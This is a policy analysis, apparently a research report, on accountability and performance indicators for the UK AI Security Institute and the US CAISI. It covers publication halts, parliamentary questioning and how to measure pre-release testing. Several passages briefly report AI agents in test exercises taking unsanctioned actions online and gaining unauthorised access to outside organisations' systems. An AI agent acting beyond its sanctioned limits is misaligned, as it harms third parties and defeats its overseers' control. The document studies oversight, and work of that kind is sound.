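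Some information is too sensitive to publish but could still go to a few members of parliament. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines the intelligence agencies in private and publishes reports with the secret parts removed. A similar arrangement for UK AISI would let someone outside government check whether its unpublished results matched its public ones.

### The American publication halt

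CAISI used to publish assessments of individual models under its own name. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation*, CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, alongside four reference models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

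These reports used American models mainly as a baseline for comparison, so the public knew fairly little about CAISI's view of American models even before the halt.

The first sign of a change came in May 2026, when the notice about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department gave no explanation, but unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on testing.

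President Trump signed that order on June 2. The following week, the same report described an instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI went on testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt affected what the public could see but not necessarily what officials knew.

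The timing was unfortunate because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same month. A public assessment by CAISI might have shown whether the evidence justified the decision.

Security could explain part of the halt, since a detailed report on hacking might help attackers. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page under its latest name, gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations". Officials may still have reasons to keep an unclassified result confidential, but they can't call it a state secret. The centre's mandate covers both American and foreign systems.

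### What has CAISI published since?

CAISI released at least two assessments of models in July, after the instruction to stop publishing, so the Associated Press's report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, came out on July 17. In the published summary, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. UK AISI had also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and found that they did about equally well on short cyber tasks. Both institutes named the models, so outsiders can see that their findings broadly agree.

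The second report was joint work with Britain. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, announced the model on July 16 and planned to let people download it by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, so defenders had a few days' warning.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, which the best American models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

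Readers can check much of this because the institutes disclosed the number of attempts, the token limit and that they had switched off the American models' safeguards. They also cautioned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single set of tasks. But they didn't name the best American models, so Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, could report only that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and "unnamed US models" averaged 76.2%.

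Leaving out the models' names also makes it easy to misidentify them. The institutes wrote that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The model with six was probably not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, but a reader could think it was because UK AISI had reported the same score for Mythos Preview in May.

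Both July reports concerned Chinese models. The administration may have exempted such reports from the halt or approved these two individually. The two reports fit CAISI's task of assessing foreign competitors, and they embarrass no American company. CAISI appears to have published no assessment of a particular model since then.

Most of what followed was about methods. In October the centre published its guidance on incidents with AI agents. On November 24 it released a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and asked for comments by February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) The public can therefore read how the centre thinks people should test models, but very little about the results of its own tests of American models.

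DualChem, the chemistry test, is a partial exception because it produced results on about 30 frontier models, but Scale AI, not CAISI, published it. Scale told FedScoop that models were generally right about half the time and often answered questions even after recognising that the answer might have dangerous uses. The government chose chemistry, so the results presumably matter to it, but the public has only the company's conclusions. Scale also has an interest in presenting the project as a success, since Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said it could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

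### Who does CAISI answer to?

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two anonymous former officials and did not name the office.

Critics feared that the White House might soften or withhold CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. The centre's main weakness in June was that decision-makers seemed to ignore it, and closer contact could help with that. But the White House had already stopped the centre's public reports, and an institute's work is harder for anyone else to check when only the president's staff see its findings.

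There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. A more immediate problem is that an informal arrangement makes it unclear who is responsible. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also run CAISI as acting director after Fall resigned in July. Congress can question Raman about the centre, but he may not be the person who decides what it publishes.

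Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press reported no answer, and the White House didn't respond to its specific questions about the centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the news agency that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The story contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

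Congress could require CAISI to publish reports. Transformer argued that establishing the centre in law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. But a law that only confirmed the centre's existence would not guarantee public reports. Congress would also have to specify what the centre must publish and who may delay publication.

The government has resisted information requests too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents. The request didn't concern CAISI's test results, but the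 documents might have helped explain why CAISI stopped publishing. Cairncross, who runs the office, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop.

### What happened when Parliament asked

British ministers have to answer written questions from members of parliament, but their answers can reveal little. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied eight days later that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. She did not mention the institute in her answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. Six months earlier the government had said it would give the institute a statutory footing, and her reply did not make clear whether it still planned to.

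Committee hearings should be a better tool because they allow follow-up questions. On July 8, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". According to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne asked how Britain could depend less on the Americans, and Narayan spoke about buying chips, finding more suppliers and building up British industry. Narayan didn't dispute the delay, but he didn't say which models it affected or whether it had held up the institute's tests. He was hardly evading the question, since Byrne had asked about national policy, but MPs learned nothing about the institute's access.

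The committee also wanted to hear from the institute. On September 7, Byrne wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had only that week confirmed a request for a meeting made in July, almost two months earlier. The institute had offered a date during the conference recess, when MPs leave Westminster for their parties' annual conferences. Byrne called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry and said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a reply by September 15 and sent a copy to Narayan.

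The institute had some excuse, because that summer it moved to a new department, got a new director and had to investigate its own agents' attacks on outsiders. But confirming a meeting takes little work, and the institute has good reason to make time for MPs because it depends on public trust.

Byrne complained about a delay, not a refusal, and the complaint doesn't show whether the meeting later took place. The committee's November report praised the institute's work, but MPs could have based that view on other evidence.

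De Zoete gave Byrne one useful written answer, confirming that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. This was much more specific than the government's usual replies, and it settled a question that the Cabinet Office had responded to by discussing a different company's model. But MPs might not have known what to ask if the Financial Times had not already reported that Anthropic was withholding the model.

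These few exchanges suggest that MPs get the most from the institute when they ask about a named model. That is difficult if the government won't say which models the institute has tested or asked for. Publishing a list of those models regularly would probably help Parliament more than another general hearing on AI.

The public also saw the directors' November letter of advice on AI progress, because Andy Burnham chose to publish it the day after it was dated. He might not have published advice that contradicted his policy. An auditor could help by reading confidential files and publishing a judgement that leaves out the secrets, but neither country's national audit office is known to have audited its institute. METR, an outside organisation, plans to review the July incident, but its review covers only that incident, and UK AISI chose METR to do it.

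## Which indicators would show that an institute is working?

There seems to be no agreed set of indicators, meaning figures that someone could collect every year to see whether an institute is doing its job. Even an auditor with access to an institute's files would have to decide what to count. But committees, researchers, campaigners, companies and the institutes themselves have all asked for or promised things that an outsider could count or check.

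### What people have proposed

One indicator is the share of new models that an institute tests before release. In 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for the naming of developers that refuse to give UK AISI early access. A full list of refusals would let anyone work out this share for UK AISI.

Several more indicators follow from the ten gaps in British law that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in November 2026. The committee wanted independent checks of developers' safety claims and, according to the Society for Computers & Law, a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. An evaluator could therefore count how often a safeguard is retested after a developer changes it. The committee would make developers report near misses as well as incidents, and an institute could keep the same record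 of its own tests.

When UK AISI reviewed its first year, it aimed to add new threats to its tests, work with more companies, and get other people to do "orders of magnitude more research" on urgent safety questions. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times more. AISI announced funding for 60 alignment projects in February 2026, but nobody can say how close it has come to that research goal without an estimate of how much research existed at the start.

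Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that tests are only part of an institute's job. They found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. An evaluator who counted only tests would undervalue an institute whose main achievement was a good standard.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that UK AISI's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test AI systems in the settings where people use them. An evaluator could then compare AISI's predictions with what happened in, say, hospitals or banks.

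OpenAI and Anthropic have made a promise that outsiders could check. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports what their representatives told the business committee about how they would respond to warnings from UK AISI or the British intelligence agencies. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate a warning immediately and could pause a model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Both cautioned that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. The companies would also judge for themselves which evidence is convincing, so a record of warnings and responses would be a more useful indicator than the promise.

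One British government figure comes closer to measuring harm. In October 2026 Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Attackers therefore have less time to exploit a known weakness. This improvement came from the monitoring service, not UK AISI, but the institute could look for similar measures of what happens after its own warnings.

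The proposals on openness are vaguer. Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of the institute's work, but he didn't say how often, so it would be hard to show that a minister had broken the promise. Outsiders could at least review the quality of the institutes' publications, as researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, have done with AI companies' system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent and verifiable each is.

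### The indicators, step by step

The table groups the indicators by the four steps from testing a model to preventing harm, and adds two that apply to an institute's work as a whole. "Derived here" marks an indicator that none of these people proposed in that form.

| Step | Indicator and who proposed it | Formula or count | Data needed, and whether they are public | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
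| Testing | Share of major releases tested beforehand (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in part) | Major releases tested beforehand / all major releases | Lists of releases, tests and refusals. Only the releases are public. | It depends on which releases count as major, and an hour's test counts as much as a month's. |
| Testing | Days of access before release (derived here) | Release date minus the date access began | Access dates, which are rarely public | The developer may change the model after the test. |
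| Accurate findings | Accuracy of forecasts (derived here, from UK AISI's mission to minimise surprise) | Average of (probability given − result)² | Dated forecasts with probabilities. Neither institute is known to publish them regularly. | Easy questions produce good scores. |
| Accurate findings | Match between tests and real use (Ada Lovelace Institute, in part) | Predictions that came true in use / predictions checked | Records from companies and regulators, mostly private | Good safeguards may prevent a harm that testers correctly thought possible. |
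| Change | Serious findings fixed and retested (business committee, in part) | Serious findings that fail to work on retest / serious findings reported | Reports, fixes and retests, mostly private | A slightly different attack may still work. |
| Change | Flaws the developer had missed (derived here) | Serious findings missing from the developer's earlier records | The developer's records, which are private | The developer might have found the flaw a week later. |
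| Change | Warnings acted on (from OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises) | Warnings that led to a pause or withdrawal / warnings of serious danger | A record of warnings and responses, which is not public | The institute may warn only when it expects the company to agree. |
| Change | Decisions that cite a finding (derived here) | Number of decisions | Official documents, partly public | Officials may cite a finding to support a decision they have already made. |
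| Change | Rules that adopt a method (derived here, from Araujo and colleagues' account of standards) | Number of rules, with binding ones counted separately | Published laws, standards and codes | Both texts may have borrowed from an older one. |
| Less harm | Time taken to fix weaknesses (British government) | Average days from discovery to repair | Government records. Only a summary is public. | Easy repairs lower the average, and others may deserve the credit. |
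| All | Share of results published (derived here) | Tests with published results / all tests | A full list of tests, which is not public | Many short reports on harmless results raise the share. |
| All | Incidents caused by testing (business committee for developers, derived here for institutes) | Test runs that affected outsiders / all test runs | Test records, public only if the institute discloses them | An institute that doesn't look for incidents will find none. |

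The forecast formula is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose UK AISI had given a 10% chance that a model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it, so the institute would have scored (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question.

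UK AISI gave no such probability, though its experts had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. One bad score wouldn't show that the institute forecasts poorly, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. It would have to publish dozens of forecasts before its average score said much about how well it forecasts.

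A count of the decisions an institute influenced can be too low as well as too high. TRT Haber reports that UK AISI gave Burnham the Zero Energy results before he spoke to MPs on November 30, and published them the next day. He may have relied on the results without saying so. If so, anyone counting citations would miss their influence.

Incident rates are especially easy to misuse. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. In UK AISI's July exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. But the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the two rates are very weak evidence of which organisation is more careful.

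How an institute describes an incident is also an indicator. Narayan told The Indian Express that the institute had "caught it and stopped it quickly". Staff did shut the runs down within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Reporting only the one-hour response would make the institute look good, but anyone trying to prevent the next incident would also want to know about the three-day delay.

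### How targets distort the work

People who know that a figure will decide their budget try to improve the figure, whether or not the work improves. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose a government rewards an institute for the number of models it tests. In this invented example, the institute has 600 working days and every model has one serious flaw. A quick check takes 20 days and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while a full test takes 100 days and has an 80% chance. The institute could run 30 quick checks and find 3 flaws on average, or run 6 full tests and find 4.8. The reward would favor quick checks even though they would find fewer flaws.

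| Choice | Models tested | Serious flaws found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks only | 30 | 3 |
| Full tests only | 6 | 4.8 |

The quick checks produce five times as many tests but find fewer flaws. A manager with a target of 20 models a year would have to choose mostly quick checks.

Rewarding an institute for the number of flaws it finds gives it a reason to look for trivial ones. If a trivial flaw takes a day to find and a serious one takes 50 days, testers can find 600 trivial flaws or 12 serious ones in 600 days. The institute could also report each small variation of one jailbreak as a separate flaw. Counting only serious flaws would help, but the testers would then have a reason to rate more flaws as serious, so someone else should check the ratings.

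The total that British ministers give for UK AISI's tests is too vague even for this purpose. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and gave the same figure six months later. The true number could have stayed at 31 or risen from 31 to 39.

Dividing the number of tests by annual budget makes the comparison between countries worse. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and gets $10 million a year, so it has completed about four evaluations per $1 million of annual budget. UK AISI has tested 30 models on a budget of roughly $88 million, or about a third of a model per $1 million. The nearly 12-fold difference is a poor measure of productivity because one figure counts evaluations and the other counts models, both totals cover several years, and UK AISI also pays for research grants and months of work on a single network.

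Other targets would distort the work in similar ways:

- An institute that wanted to publish a larger share of its results could avoid sensitive subjects such as biological weapons.
- One that wanted more of its findings fixed could report only flaws that developers could easily repair.
- One that wanted no incidents could stop running the tests most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour.

It would be safer to report figures in pairs that are hard to game together. An institute should report the share of releases it tested alongside the number of days of access it had, and the number of flaws it found alongside how many of them the developer had missed. An institute could still game a pair, but that would take more effort, and the government could reduce the incentive by leaving all of these figures out of its funding formula.

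### Which figures need an auditor?

Outsiders can already check which rules adopt an institute's methods, and they could score its forecasts if it published them. For most of the other indicators, someone with access to confidential records would have to publish totals. The most important of these are how many serious findings developers fixed, how many flaws the institute found that developers had missed, how many days of access it had, and what share of its results were published.

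An auditor could report, for example, that 15 of an institute's 24 serious findings no longer worked when the institute retested them. That figure wouldn't help an attacker, and Parliament would learn much more from it than from a statement that the institute works closely with developers.

Developers already do some of this themselves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked. OpenAI reported elsewhere that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is the right kind of measurement, but the company chose the attacks and marked its own results. The figures also don't separate UK AISI's jailbreaks from anyone else's.

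Flaws that the developer missed are harder to count, because a company can later claim that it already knew about them. A developer could prevent this dispute by giving the auditor a dated list of known flaws before the institute reports. The auditor would compare that list with the institute's findings and publish the number of new flaws and the number found by both teams. The overlap would help to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

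A public auditor could examine an institute's files, but would probably need the developer's consent or a new law to see the developer's files. The auditor could still use the institute's files to establish how many days of access the institute had, what share of its results it published, and how many fixes it retested.

Parliament can check how readily the institute answers questions without needing an auditor. UK AISI appeared at a public hearing on October 13, about three months after the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first asked to meet it, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It was on the last panel with senior officials, after MPs had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and current representatives of four AI companies. Three months was slow, but the committee got its evidence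 before it published its report.

### How many September releases did UK AISI test?

The share of releases tested beforehand looks like the simplest of these indicators. The public record for September 2026 is good enough to calculate it, but the result can be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

ITPro named five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept within the United States. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because Politico reported that the White House asked the companies to withhold them but did not report what the companies did.

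The figure depends on which models count and on what one believes about those three:

| Releases counted | If UK AISI didn't get the three models | If it tested all three | If the three are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All except Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Only GPT-6 Astra, as the month's one big advance | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

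For all five models, the most likely figure is 20%. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed a Telegraph report that Washington had reversed the restriction after Narayan lobbied against it, which suggests that a restriction had existed. But Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, which could mean that the institute never lost it. This evidence doesn't prove that UK AISI missed all three models. If it received them only in October, though, that was too late to count, because they had gone on sale on September 22.

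The last row of the table is based on a standard in a letter to Liam Byrne from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that UK AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The standard is sensible for choosing what to test, because a small institute shouldn't spend weeks on every minor version. It is much too flexible as a measure of success, because the institute would be deciding which models counted after it knew which ones it had tested. If Mythos 5.1 was also a jump, the figure falls from 100% to 50%.

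Counting companies instead of models would also make the institute look more effective than it is. A minister told Parliament that UK AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. A developer could still count as engaged if it let the institute test one model and withheld the next five.

Including two more models widens the range to between one in seven (14%) and six in seven (86%). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026), and it isn't publicly known whether UK AISI had tested it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on September 30 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), and the institute was testing it by October 12. That counts as testing before release if release means general availability,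 but perhaps not if it means the day the first customers got the model.

Even seven models aren't a full list of September's releases, and with so few, one company's decision changes the result a lot. A year's figures would be steadier, but they would be meaningful only if the institute said in advance which models counted, for example every model for which a leading developer publishes a new system card, and then published the date it got access to each. Ministers would have to stop refusing to comment on individual models, at least once those models were on sale.

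### UK AISI and CAISI side by side

An empty cell in this table means that there is no good public evidence, not that the answer is zero.

| Indicator | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed | Over 30 models by April 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Share of the five September 2026 releases tested beforehand | 20% to 80%, probably 20% | |
| Days of access before release | | |
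| Accuracy of forecasts | No scores, but it underestimated progress in hacking at least three times | |
| Match between tests and real use | | |
| Share of serious findings fixed and retested | | |
| Flaws the developer had missed | Apparently some of the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | Apparently two in ChatGPT Agent |
| Warnings of serious danger acted on | | |
| Decisions that cite a finding | Ministers' letter to businesses in April 2026, and Burnham's announcements in November | |
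| Rules that adopt its methods | Voluntary guidance from the institutes' network | The same guidance, which builds on work by CAISI's parent agency |
| Reduction in harm | | |
| Share of results published | | |
| Incidents caused by testing | 10 of 122 runs in one exercise in July 2026 | |

UK AISI has entries in more rows than CAISI. The difference in government decisions is probably real, since it fits what is known about each institute's standing with ministers and officials. Some of the other differences may come from what the institutes publish. UK AISI has an incident on its record because it disclosed one. CAISI's empty cell could mean that its tests have never affected outsiders, that nobody noticed when they did, or that the government kept an incident quiet.

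CAISI has also done work that can't be scored in the table. The contents lists of two Anthropic system cards include red teaming with CAISI on biological risks, though the headings of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 don't mention CAISI. Anthropic evidently gave CAISI a part in some of its most sensitive tests, but the headings don't show whether CAISI found anything or whether Anthropic acted on it.

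CAISI gets about one-eighth as much money a year as UK AISI, according to the Associated Press, so expecting equal results from both would be unfair to CAISI.

Both institutes could fill several of the empty cells without revealing secrets. They already know when they got each model, how many serious flaws they reported and how many fixes they retested. Congress has a practical reason to ask CAISI for such figures. FedScoop reported that Obernolte withdrew his funding amendment because nobody knew how much the centre needed. Records of how long each test took and how many releases CAISI skipped for lack of staff would help Congress estimate that amount.
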